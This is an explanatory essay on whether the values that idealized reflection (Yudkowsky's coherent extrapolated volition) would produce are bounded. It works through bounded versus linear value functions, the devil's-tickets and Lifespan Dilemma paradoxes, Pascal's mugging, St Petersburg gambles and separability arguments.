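# Would idealized human values be bounded? Path dependence and extrapolated volition

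## What is extrapolated volition, and what does it mean for values to be bounded?

Extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want if they knew more, thought better and had reflected as they wish to reflect. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as the goal to give a machine far more capable than humans, because he did not trust himself or anyone else to write down the right goal directly. The idea also applies without machines, since anyone who asks "what would I think about this if I understood it better?" is extrapolating their own volition to a small degree.

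Such a process would have to settle whether there is a limit to how much value the world can contain. Values with such a limit are bounded. Some people feel that a civilisation of a few billion flourishing lives would be about as good as the world needs to be, so a second one just like it would add little. Others feel that the second would add exactly as much as the first, and so would the billionth civilisation. If the limit is low, people could achieve nearly all possible value around a single star, whereas if there is no limit, a future confined to one star might miss almost all the value people could have achieved. The question is whether idealized reflection leads to one of these answers, and whether it leads to the same one each time.

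### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's "decision" and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He gives several accounts of what has gone wrong: Fred will be disappointed by box A; he will look back and wish he had chosen box B; he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along; and he would have asked for box B if he had known one simple fact. The case is easy because these accounts all agree, but they can disagree in other cases. For example, a person might look back contentedly on a choice only because the choice changed what they care about.

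The example is harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the question is how to write a well-behaved AI. He would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky remarks that different possible Freds who had all absorbed this education would probably write different AIs.

His definition has four main clauses, and he gives an illustration of each. Extrapolated volition is what people would want if they:

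- *knew more*, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was;
- *thought faster*, like someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, and who would find a much simpler way after another week's thought;
- *were more the people they wished they were*, as when Fred means to kill a man named Steve and says it is to protect others, while his real motive is a hatred that he himself thinks is never a good reason to kill;
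- *had grown up farther together*, because people form their views in company, and a person extrapolated alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what that person would come to want.

The word "coherent" in the title concerns groups. The proposal gives weight to what many extrapolated people would want in common, but not by simple majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%. The process must also be one that people would, on reflection, want for themselves.

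*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on the explanatory website Arbital, reduces the individual version to three directions of change: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge and self-control. Someone lacks knowledge, for example, when they ask a friend for orange juice without knowing that the refrigerator holds only lemonade. Someone lacks an argument when they want revenge on a rival family but would change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. A dispute about whether value has a ceiling seems to depend much more on arguments, as in the revenge case, than on missing facts.

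Yudkowsky also proposed three measures of how an extrapolation can go badly. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

*Spread* is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can foresee or compute, their volition about the banana is spread out. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

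The measures are meant to limit what anyone may do based on an extrapolation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

### Idealizing subjectivism

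The proposal is related to a wider family of views in moral philosophy called idealizing subjectivism, which holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of that person would value it. The idealization procedure is whatever process turns the person's actual attitudes into the idealized ones, for example by supplying information, working through arguments, and removing errors. The endpoint of a run of this procedure is the settled set of values it produces.

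For an idealizing subjectivist, the endpoint of a person's careful reflection makes something valuable for that person. There is no further fact to check the endpoint against, so two people who reach different endpoints may both be right. Someone who thinks that value exists independently of anyone's attitudes can also recommend careful reflection, but as a way of finding out what is valuable. On that view, if two careful people reach different endpoints, at least one of them has made a mistake. Whether an idealized self should have the authority to determine what is valuable for the actual one is disputed.

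One can accept extrapolated volition as a practical target without accepting it as a theory of value. People who cannot agree on what is good might still agree to act on what they would all want after reflection. But both uses require the process of reflection to give a reasonably definite result.

### Value functions

To define a ceiling on value precisely, we need a value function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number. If people only chose between outcomes that were certain to happen, the numbers would only need to rank the outcomes. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) explain in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* why the numbers must do more than this when chance is involved. Suppose someone prefers a 1% probability of outcome A to the certainty of outcome B. A simple way to represent this preference is to give A more than 100 times the value of B, and then multiply each value by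 its probability. The sum of these products is the expected value of the gamble.

Not every set of preferences can be represented by a value function. Forethought's essay *No Easy Eutopia* lists the standard conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous. A person must be able to compare any two prospects, must not prefer in circles, must not let a vanishingly small change in probability reverse a clear preference, and must not change their mind between two prospects merely because the same third prospect is mixed into both. Someone who meets these conditions ranks gambles as if by the expected value of some value function. In Arbital's example, someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions has no value function for pizza. Asking whether extrapolated volition is bounded therefore assumes that reflection would resolve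 at least this much inconsistency.

The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every number or adding 17 to each leaves every choice the same. Forethought therefore sets extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach at 1. A certain future with value 0.9 is then exactly as good as a 90% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of extinction.

Values are linear if value grows in proportion to the resources used well, without limit. They are bounded if there is a finite limit that the value of an outcome cannot exceed, however large the outcome. More can still always be better under bounded values, as long as all the further gains add up to less than some fixed amount. So a person with linear values and a person with bounded values may rank all outcomes in the same order when the outcomes are certain, and differ only in how they choose between gambles.

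### A sure thing against a gamble

Let *x* be the amount of resources well used and *k* a constant that sets the scale, and take as the bounded function

V(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k).

This function is 0 when *x* is 0, rises steeply at first, and approaches 1 without reaching it. Suppose a person can choose between a sure 5*k* and a gamble with a 10% chance of 1000*k* and a 90% chance of nothing. With the bounded function, the sure thing is worth 1 − e^(−5), or about 0.993, while the gamble is worth about 0.1 because its prize is worth almost exactly 1. With linear value, counted in units of *k*, the sure thing is worth 5 and the gamble is worth 10% of 1000, which is 100. A person with bounded values therefore strongly prefers the sure thing, and a person with linear values strongly prefers the gamble.

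The table adds two further value functions. Only comparisons along a row mean anything, since each function has its own scale.

| Value function | Sure 5*k* | 10% chance of 1000*k* | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x/k | 5 | 100 | Gamble |
| Logarithmic: ln(1 + x/k) | 1.79 | 0.69 | Sure thing |
| Bounded: 1 − e^(−x/k) | 0.993 | 0.1 | Sure thing |
| Bounded, with a scale a million times larger | 0.000005 | 0.0001 | Gamble |

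Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) gives the general rule that, under a bounded value function, a sure outcome beats any gamble that otherwise yields nothing if the chance of winning is smaller than the value of the sure outcome divided by the maximum. For the bounded function here, that ratio is 0.993, so no prize, however large, would justify giving up the sure 5*k* for a chance below 99.3%. The essay also offers a reason why value might have a ceiling. On its view, the value of a world depends partly on how varied its good experiences are, each near-copy of an existing experience adds less than the last, and the possible variety is limited.

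Real choices like this could involve much larger numbers. Forethought estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, and compares a guaranteed, very good future within our solar system with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view the gamble is vastly better, because a 0.001% chance of 20 billion galaxies is worth as much as a guaranteed 200,000. Many people find that hard to accept, which is one of the main motives for supposing that value is bounded.

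Bounded value has awkward consequences of its own. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of such gambles must be reckless (it recommends giving up a sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one), be timid (at some point it recommends against trading a gain for a slightly less likely one, however much larger), or reject transitivity (the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C).

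### What a ceiling is not

A value function can have diminishing returns without being bounded, though the two properties are easy to confuse. The logarithm in the table flattens as *x* grows but has no upper limit. A person with logarithmic values turns down the 10% gamble at a prize of 1000*k*, as a person with bounded values does, but would take it if the prize rose to a little over 60 million *k*. For any smaller chance of winning, some still larger prize would also make the gamble the better option. The two people agree about moderate prizes and disagree only about enormous ones, so it is hard to tell by introspection which kind of values one has.

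Even if value has a ceiling, we may never come near it. In the last row of the table, the function is bounded, but the gamble is still almost exactly 20 times as good as the sure thing, as it is with linear value, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Forethought argues that value is probably linear in practice on any view that caps the value of the whole universe, because the universe is so large, and probably contains so much of value elsewhere, that whatever humanity adds is tiny by comparison.

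That argument depends on the shape of the curve. With a function such as x/(x + k), a large amount of value elsewhere straightens the part of the curve within human reach, and someone who would have taken the sure 5*k* in an otherwise empty universe comes to prefer the gamble. With 1 − e^(−x/k), an amount *b* of value elsewhere multiplies the worth of every further gain by the same factor, e^(−b/k), so it does not change any choice between gambles. This function is nearly linear when *k* is large, but a large universe does not by itself make *k* large.

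For practical purposes, the interesting claim is often that values are satiable in resources, meaning that they come close to their maximum with a small share of the resources available. This is stronger than boundedness. Bounded values with a very large *k* are not satiable, and they are hard to distinguish from linear values in any choice people will actually face.

Sandberg and Manheim argue for a separate limit that comes from physics. Unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways, they say, any decision can bring about only a finite amount of value. Economic growth of 2% a year for 100,000 years would multiply world output by about 10^860, whereas the volume anyone can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. A finite region also has only finitely many possible arrangements of matter, so the best can be only finitely many steps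 above the worst. They apply this even to people who regard one good as infinitely better than another. Suppose someone thinks that no number of blueberries could make up for the loss of one banana. If the universe has room for at most M blueberries, then valuing a banana at M + 1 and a blueberry at 1 leads to all the same choices.

These limits restrict which outcomes are available, but they don't change how people would choose among them. If the reachable universe could supply at most 50*k*, the prize of 1000*k* would be impossible, and a person with linear values would be indifferent between a 10% chance of 50*k* and a sure 5*k*. If the chance of winning rose to 50%, that person would take the gamble, valuing it at 25 and the sure option at 5, while a person with the bounded function would still refuse it, valuing it at 0.5 and the sure option at 0.993.

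Bounded values and linear values limited only by physics also differ in how much they are affected by discoveries about the universe. Forethought notes that around the 1920s, cosmologists began to appreciate that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. This multiplied the stakes for someone with linear values but changed almost nothing for someone who would be nearly satisfied with a single planet. Physics also protects against wild gambles only to the extent that one is confident in the physics, while a ceiling in the value function holds whatever the laws of nature turn out to be. Sandberg and Manheim accept that it is reasonable to leave a very small probability that those laws permit infinities.

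### Three suspects

Anyone could correct Fred's mistake by looking in the box, but no similar observation would settle whether value has a ceiling. Two people can agree about every fact and probability in the example above and still choose differently, so a person who switches views on reflection must be moved mostly by argument and intuition. Reflection might therefore be path-dependent, meaning that its endpoint could vary with the route taken even when the starting point and total information are the same. Yudkowsky allowed that an extrapolation might have several self-consistent stopping places.

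There are three places to look for path dependence. One is the choice of which intuitions to hold fixed. Philosophers often describe the goal of moral reflection as reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person has adjusted their particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. Someone who will not give up the judgement that a sure and excellent future beats a one-in-a-million gamble will adjust their principles until value has an upper bound. Another person may instead hold on to the principle that a vastly larger gain is worth a slightly larger risk, conclude that value has no upper bound, and come to see the attachment to the sure thing as a bias.

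The order in which a person hears the arguments can also affect what they conclude. Someone who hears the case against long shots first may have settled on a ceiling on value by the time they hear the case for unlimited value, and may treat that case as a puzzle to explain away. If they had heard the arguments in the opposite order, they might have thought the ceiling needed explaining instead.

The last factor is who does the reflecting. For a single person this is part of the starting point rather than the route, but for a group it is part of the procedure, because people who develop their values together influence one another, so it matters who is included. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) offers a hopeful comparison with powered flight, which is common even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, because designers were aiming for it. However,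 engineers could see whether their machines flew, and people reflecting on their values may have no comparable test.

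## Why can't all our intuitions about large goods and small chances be kept?

People who reflect on their values may have no outside test of the result, but they can check whether their judgements are consistent. Common judgements about large goods and small chances conflict. Francis's *Summary* of the paper by Beckstead and Thomas gives two everyday examples. It would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. Someone who borrowed £20,000 from a loan shark to book a party, because they could win the lottery the next day, would be reckless. Nearly everyone agrees with both verdicts, and they seem compatible, but a long series of small risks, each for a much larger reward, can end in a gamble far worse than the loan.

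### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering further swaps, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
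|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

In the story the devil talks fast, and the dying person makes 50,000 trades in an hour and dies that night.

These three judgements cannot all be true. Each trade seems like an improvement, since it removes 0.1% of the chance and makes the prize ten times as large. The ticket after 10,000 trades seems worse than the sure year. And "better than" seems to be transitive, so if every ticket is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first.

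The argument works for any good that can come in arbitrarily large amounts, such as lives saved or centuries of flourishing civilisation. If someone thinks 0.1% is too much to give up, the devil can take off a millionth at a time and make more trades. He need not use multiples of ten either. The argument requires only that, at each stage, some larger prize would make up for a slightly lower chance.

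### What each way out costs

One response is to accept the whole chain, and with it recklessness. Someone who does this will give up 100 more years of life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite lifespan, and will almost certainly die at once. Beckstead and Thomas allow that our resistance to this might be a mistake. We find enormous payoffs hard to comprehend, and in real life anyone offered such a bet would have good reason to suspect a trick or a hallucination. Perhaps the reckless choice would be reasonable if the case were as simple as described. But they also raise other objections to recklessness, which involve gambles with infinitely many possible prizes.

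The doubt about large numbers also applies to the individual trades. Nobody can picture the difference between 10^5,000 and 10^5,001 years, so anyone confident that the 5,001st trade is a great improvement is relying on a general principle, not on an intuition about the two prizes.

The timid response is to refuse some trade. At that point no prize, however large, would make up for a slightly lower chance of winning. A defender might say this is not so bad, because by then the person has something enormous to lose. Beckstead and Thomas answer with the example of a raffle in which someone has a 10% chance of drawing a golden ticket, which sets off a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to change the mechanism so that it saves 10,000 lives, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves 999. This looks like an excellent change. The next change raises the usual number to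 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a malfunction to 998. After 1,000 changes, the mechanism saves 10^1003 lives when it works and none when it malfunctions.

Together, the changes replace a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003. Someone who is timid about that exchange must reject at least one of the engineer's changes. Yet each change loses at most one life, in an outcome with only a 0.1% chance, and otherwise saves ten times as many people.

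Timidity also affects choices where no probability is small. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life is already very close to the maximum, and a fair coin decides between happiness and misery:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The extra years in B add almost nothing to the value of heads, so one more second of misery can outweigh them, and a person with such values will choose A. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible. They also object that timid choices can depend on what happens to people in distant parts of the universe.

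The remaining possibility is to deny transitivity, so that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is still worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave discussion of this option to other writers. They are not inclined to accept it, but they think readers could fairly become more confident in it, since they have raised new problems for the alternatives and none for this one. Denying transitivity would also mean there is no value function to be bounded or unbounded.

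### From the trades to a ceiling

For anyone who ranks gambles by expected value, the choice between recklessness and timidity is the same as the choice between unbounded and bounded value. Let V(0) be the value of the original sure good and V(n) the value of the prize after *n* trades, and count getting nothing as 0. The *n*th trade is an improvement only if

0.999 × V(n) > V(n − 1).

So each prize must be worth at least about 0.1% more than the one before. Over many trades these increases compound, which gives

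V(n) > V(0) / 0.999^n.

After 10,000 trades, the prize must be worth more than 22,000 times the original good. This minimum grows without limit as the number of trades increases, so a person who would accept a suitable trade at every stage has an unbounded value function.

Now suppose there is a ceiling at twice the value of the original good. After 692 trades, the prize must be worth 1.998 times the original, which is still possible. After 693, it would have to be worth slightly more than twice the original, which is above the ceiling. The person can therefore accept at most 692 trades, which would leave them with just over a 50% chance of getting the prize.

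Raising the ceiling allows more trades, but the number of trades grows much more slowly than the ceiling. A ceiling of ten times the original value allows at most 2,301 trades, and a ceiling of a million times allows at most 13,808. With the higher ceiling, a person could accept all 10,000 trades and end up with a 0.0045% chance of getting anything. A ceiling guarantees that the person will eventually refuse, but possibly long after most people would have stopped.

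The refusal can also come much earlier than the maximum number of trades suggests. Suppose the person's values follow the bounded function V(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k), with *k* equal to 100 years. One year is worth about a hundredth of the ceiling, which in principle leaves room for some 4,600 trades. But the devil's prizes grow so quickly that after three trades the prize is worth nearly as much as the ceiling. The person then has a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years, and the fourth trade would give a 99.6% chance of 10,000. That trade would lower the expected value from 0.9970 to 0.9960, so the person refuses.

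A logarithmic function has no ceiling, but someone with logarithmic values also stops trading in this chain after about a thousand trades. Each tenfold increase adds the same amount of value, and eventually that amount is too small to make up for losing 0.1% of everything gained so far. The devil can get this person to resume trading by making the prizes grow faster, but someone with the bounded function would refuse however large the prizes were.

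Beckstead and Thomas give a short general proof. If value has no upper bound, then for any sure good and any probability *p*, however small, some prize is worth more than 1/*p* times as much as the sure good, and a chance *p* of that prize has the higher expected value. For a one-in-a-trillion chance, the prize has to be worth more than a trillion times as much. Conversely, if for every *p* some prize is good enough to justify the gamble, then for every multiple of the sure good some prize is worth more, so value has no upper bound.

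### Caution without a ceiling

In standard expected utility theory, caution about the size of a prize appears as a value function that flattens as the prize grows. To avoid recklessness about long shots, the function must flatten so much that it never rises above some fixed height. A person can describe this ceiling as a limit on how good things can be or as extreme caution about very good things, but their choices are the same under either description. So someone who turns down long shots purely out of caution still has a bounded value function.

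The philosopher Lara Buchak defends an alternative that treats caution separately. On her theory, a person adjusts the probabilities with a risk function *r*, so that a chance *p* of a prize *y* is worth r(p) × u(y), where u(y) is the utility of the prize. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this does not prevent recklessness. If *r* squares every probability, for instance, a 0.0045% chance counts as about 2 in a billion. The prize must then be worth about 490 million times the sure good, instead of 22,000 times, but without a ceiling on utility some prize will still be large enough.

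A more drastic idea is to ignore any probability below some tiny threshold, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. But the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. A 50% chance of ten happy years is also a very large number of tiny chances, one for each way those years might go. If each falls below the threshold, the rule implies that a person should be indifferent to the whole offer, which is clearly wrong.

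Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of a gamble's possible outcomes, except to break ties. This avoids recklessness even if value has no ceiling. But if the threshold is 0.00001, a person who follows the rule will still give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize, which is hardly less objectionable. Near the threshold, the rule is also more timid than a ceiling would be, because it treats creating 10^80 lives with a probability slightly below the threshold as no better than creating a single life with a probability slightly above it. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* proposes a principled reason for having a threshold, which is that very small probabilities violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, but the threshold's exact location remains somewhat arbitrary.

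### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky (2009) put a version of the chain to readers of the discussion site LessWrong in *The Lifespan Dilemma*. It begins with a 20% chance of dying within the hour and an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. A completely trustworthy being called Omega offers a trade for one penny. The chance of survival falls by one part in a million, from 80% to 79.99992%, and the new lifespan is 10 raised to the power of the old one. Omega then offers a similar trade for free.

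The new lifespan is 10 to the power of the old one, rather than ten times as long, so the gain is large even for someone who values lifespan logarithmically. The logarithm of the lifespan goes from ten billion to a 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

After roughly 2.3 billion trades, the reader has one chance in 10^1000 of an indescribably long life and will otherwise die within the hour. Omega now offers the original 80% chance back for another penny, and the reader gladly pays. They have spent two cents to return to where they started, and the usual objection to circular preferences is that they lead people to do this.

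Omega then replaces the ticket, for free, with an 80% chance of a much longer life, and proposes a new series of trades. The lifespans will grow even faster, and the first trade reduces the chance of survival by only one part in ten billion. Refusing it means turning down a far better bargain than the ones accepted earlier, but anyone who accepts knows that continuing to make such trades would leave them with almost no chance of survival.

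Yudkowsky did not offer a solution. He thought that some well-known puzzles about very large numbers had obvious answers, but he wrote that this one "actually confuses me". He started from Wei Dai's argument against unbounded value, which was that a person who puts unbounded value on lifespan must be willing to swap an 80% chance of a long life for an almost infinitely smaller chance of a sufficiently longer one. Yudkowsky added the small steps between these two gambles, so that anyone who rejects Dai's swap must also reject a step that looks like a bargain. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Lifespan Dilemma* (2012) gives two ways to decline the swap: use a bounded utility function, or stop maximising expected utility.

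The readers disagreed. One argued that moral intuitions are brain reactions with no consistent theory behind them, so a person should "just arbitrarily refuse some step". Another would have stopped at a survival chance of around 79%, because going from a one-in-five to a one-in-four chance of dying soon seemed a huge change. When someone asked why a person should stop at one decimal place and not the next, a third reader answered that everyone's preferences are arbitrary. Another found the result of taking every step perfectly reasonable.

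One reader defended a ceiling by arguing that physics allows only a finite amount of fun. He later conceded that this did not remove the paradox, because under the terms of Omega's offer the physical resources will not run out. A different objection to a ceiling does not involve risk. Suppose Omega leaves the chance of survival at 80% and offers a vastly longer life for one penny. Someone whose values are already close enough to their maximum would keep the penny, which the reader who raised the case thought absurd.

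A comment thread is poor evidence about people in general. But these readers mostly accepted Omega's terms and understood the arithmetic, and still disagreed about which judgement to give up.

### Pascal's mugging

The first trade in the Lifespan Dilemma seems obviously right, but in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the firm intuition is to refuse. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless given five dollars. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s in it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger again. The threat is almost certainly empty, and hardly anyone would pay. But if the badness of the deaths grows in proportion to their number, even a 1 in 10^100 chance that the stranger is telling the truth makes the expected loss from refusing vastly greater than five dollars.

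Yudkowsky doubted that the threat's probability would fall fast enough to offset the higher stakes as the number rises. Formal versions of Occam's razor make a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is, and "3^^^^3" takes only a few symbols to write. Adding one more arrow makes the description slightly longer and the number vastly larger, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

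In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat, and Pascal hands over his wallet for a tiny chance of 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value, and the two discuss how far this would protect him from the next mugger. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger is a stranger in a pub who wants a pint. He claims no magical powers. He appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and to the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, so disbelief in magic is not a complete defence.

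A limit on how good things can be would let someone refuse Bostrom's mugger, who promises Pascal a huge benefit. That person would still pay Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens 3^^^^3 deaths, unless there were also a limit on how bad things can be. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of this second limit, because further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

Even with both limits, whether the person should refuse to pay depends on how bad the worst possible outcome is and how likely paying is to prevent it. If that outcome is a trillion times as bad as losing five dollars, the person should pay the five dollars whenever the chance that paying will prevent it is greater than one in a trillion.

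### The judgement held fixed

Bostrom's mugger asks people to give up a nearly certain good for a tiny chance of something vastly better. Omega's trades lead to the same kind of exchange, but over billions of steps. People who accept Omega's first trade, and see no relevant difference between it and the later ones, end up with unbounded values. Anyone who would refuse the mugger whatever he promised, but still ranks gambles by expected value, must accept an upper limit on value and reject at least one of Omega's later trades.

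The chain's 10,000 apparent improvements are all instances of one principle, so they should not count as 10,000 independent judgements against its one apparent absurdity. It is harder to say how firmly to hold that principle. Our confidence in it comes from the early trades, where the prizes are ten or a hundred years and we have some idea of what we would be getting. A person could keep those judgements and still doubt that the principle applies to prizes of 10^5,000 years. A defender of unbounded value can reply that the late trades are no different in kind from the early ones, and that our inability to imagine such large prizes is no reason to think their value is bounded.

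Consistency cannot settle this, because a person can be consistent either way. If idealization only removed contradictions, two people who started out agreeing about every case could still end up with different values, depending on which judgement each could not give up.

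## Do the arguments force one answer on everyone who reflects?

As well as removing contradictions, people who reflect encounter general principles they had never considered and work out what follows from them. If one of these principles were undeniable once understood and settled whether value has a ceiling, everyone who reflected long enough would reach the same answer, whatever route they took. Philosophers have proposed such principles on both sides. The main arguments for a ceiling concern gambles with infinitely many possible prizes, and the main arguments against one concern people too far away for our choices to affect.

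### A gamble better than all its prizes

In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, the player wins 2^n years of happy life. This has probability 2^(−n), so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected number of years. There are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected number is infinite. A person with linear values should prefer the gamble to any fixed number of years, even though there is a 97% chance that it pays 32 years or less.

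A ceiling on value keeps the gamble's expected value finite. If V(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k) and *k* is 100 years, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed seven years. A logarithmic value function also gives the gamble a modest worth, but with any value function that has no ceiling, the expected value becomes infinite again if the prizes grow fast enough.

The gamble is better than every prize it can pay, which is a deeper problem than its infinite expected value, which is strange but not contradictory. Suppose someone can have the winnings from either of two St Petersburg games, played with separate coins. The games offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they seem equally good. If the person learned that game one had paid some finite number of years, as it must, they would prefer the still unknown winnings from game two. So they can tell in advance that they will prefer game two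 whatever they learn about game one. By the same reasoning, they will prefer game one whatever they learn about game two.

Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs published this argument in 2021. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, uses a version of it to prove that two principles together rule out recklessness, which he calls fanaticism:

- *Stochastic dominance.* If two options give the same probabilities of equally good outcomes, they are equally good. If one option gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher probability of reaching some level, it is better.
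- *Reflection.* If X would not be better than Y given any possible answer to some question, then X is not better than Y now.

Russell supports a close relative of the reflection principle with an argument about information. Suppose you commit to taking an offer only if full information would show that taking it is at least as good as leaving it. This policy should never be worse than simply leaving the offer, but the policy can be worse if this principle fails.

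These results depend on the assumption that reflection holds even for questions with infinitely many possible answers, such as how much a St Petersburg game has paid. The *sure-thing principle*, which is roughly reflection for questions with finitely many answers, is compatible with unbounded value. So are the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions when applied to gambles with finitely many outcomes, since someone who ranks such gambles by the expected number of happy years meets all of them.

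An older result has the same source. Leonard Savage gave seven axioms for rational choice in 1954, and Peter Fishburn later showed that they imply a bounded value function. The first six axioms imply that gambles with finitely many prizes are ranked by expected value, and they don't require the value function to be bounded. The seventh extends the theory to gambles with infinitely many prizes. It implies that one gamble is at least as good as another if it is at least as good as every prize the other could yield.

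This requires a ceiling, as a variation on the St Petersburg gamble shows. The variation pays three years instead of two when the first toss lands heads. Each gamble is better than every prize of the other, so by the seventh axiom they are equally good. But the variation pays more in a case with 50% probability and the same in every other case, so by the sure-thing principle it must be better. The contradiction disappears only if no gamble is better than all its prizes, and that requires a ceiling. Paul Christiano's impossibility results for unbounded utilities, published in 2022, also depend on gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

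A defender of unbounded value can therefore keep the sure-thing principle for finite cases and reject its infinite extension. This has precedent, since many rules that hold in finite cases fail in infinite ones. But Russell objects that it seems unprincipled, because the reasons for the finite principle, regret and the value of information, apply just as well to infinite cases. He also doesn't think we can ignore infinite gambles as unreal, since there are infinitely many live possibilities for what our universe is like. Finally, he cites a proof by Lauwers which implies that, if value is unbounded, nobody could write down a rule that extends expected value to rank every pair of gambles.

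### Lives in ancient Egypt

The case against a ceiling begins with the idea that lives we cannot affect should make no difference to what we ought to do. Jefferson McMahan and Derek Parfit used this idea in the 1980s against the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. On that view, the happiness of the ancient Egyptians affects the average and so partly determines whether it is good to have a child, which means a couple might need to study ancient Egypt before deciding.

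Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* raises the same objection to theories that avoid recklessness. Suppose value levels off as x/(x + k), where *x* is the total good in all of history. If the world contains nothing else, a sure 5*k* is worth 0.833, and a 10% chance of 1000*k* is worth about 0.1. Now suppose ancient Egypt contained 100*k*. Then history has a value of 0.9906 with the sure option and an expected value of 0.9910 with the gamble. The gamble is now better, although neither option affects the Egyptians.

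The function 1 − e^(−x/k) avoids this objection, because adding a fixed background never changes how it ranks gambles. Russell uses a similar function to show a drawback. If we extend the function to outcomes with more misery than happiness, it falls ever faster and has no lower limit. At −10*k* it is about −22,000. Someone with these values would rather the world contained nothing than accept the best possible future with a 1-in-20,000 risk of 10*k* of net misery. For any smaller risk, some greater misery would lead them to the same choice. More generally, Russell proves that, given the sure-thing principle and a few other assumptions, anyone whose choices ignore a fixed background must be reckless about good outcomes, bad outcomes, or both.

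Beckstead and Thomas apply a similar idea to uncertain backgrounds. Suppose option X gives a 99% chance of a million happy lives, and option Y gives a 1% chance of a thousand. X is clearly better. Suppose also that a distant galaxy contains a thousand happy lives in exactly the cases where X would succeed.

| | 99% probability | 1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1,000 |
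| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 |
| X with distant galaxy | 1,001,000 | 0 |
| Y with distant galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under *separability*, distant lives are irrelevant, meaning that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better. If separability holds, a 99% chance of saving 1,001,000 lives is better than saving a certain 1,000. The devil offers this kind of trade on the deathbed, and the same reasoning supports every later trade in his chain. Anyone who refuses one of those trades must let events in the distant galaxy affect the choice.

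Another of Wilkinson's arguments concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which we know even less than about Egypt. Suppose we are very uncertain how much value existed there, with some chance that its history was extremely good and some chance that it was extremely bad. A small sure gain raises the total slightly in every case, while a long shot at a vast gain raises it enormously in a few. If our uncertainty is wide enough, the long shot raises the probability of reaching any given total more than the sure gain does. The long shot is then better by stochastic dominance, a principle that even a timid person accepts.

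Now suppose archaeologists discovered exactly what had happened in the valley. If a known background makes no difference, the timid person would no longer think the long shot better, whatever the archaeologists had found. So the person thinks the long shot better today while knowing that years of research would change their mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than recklessness.

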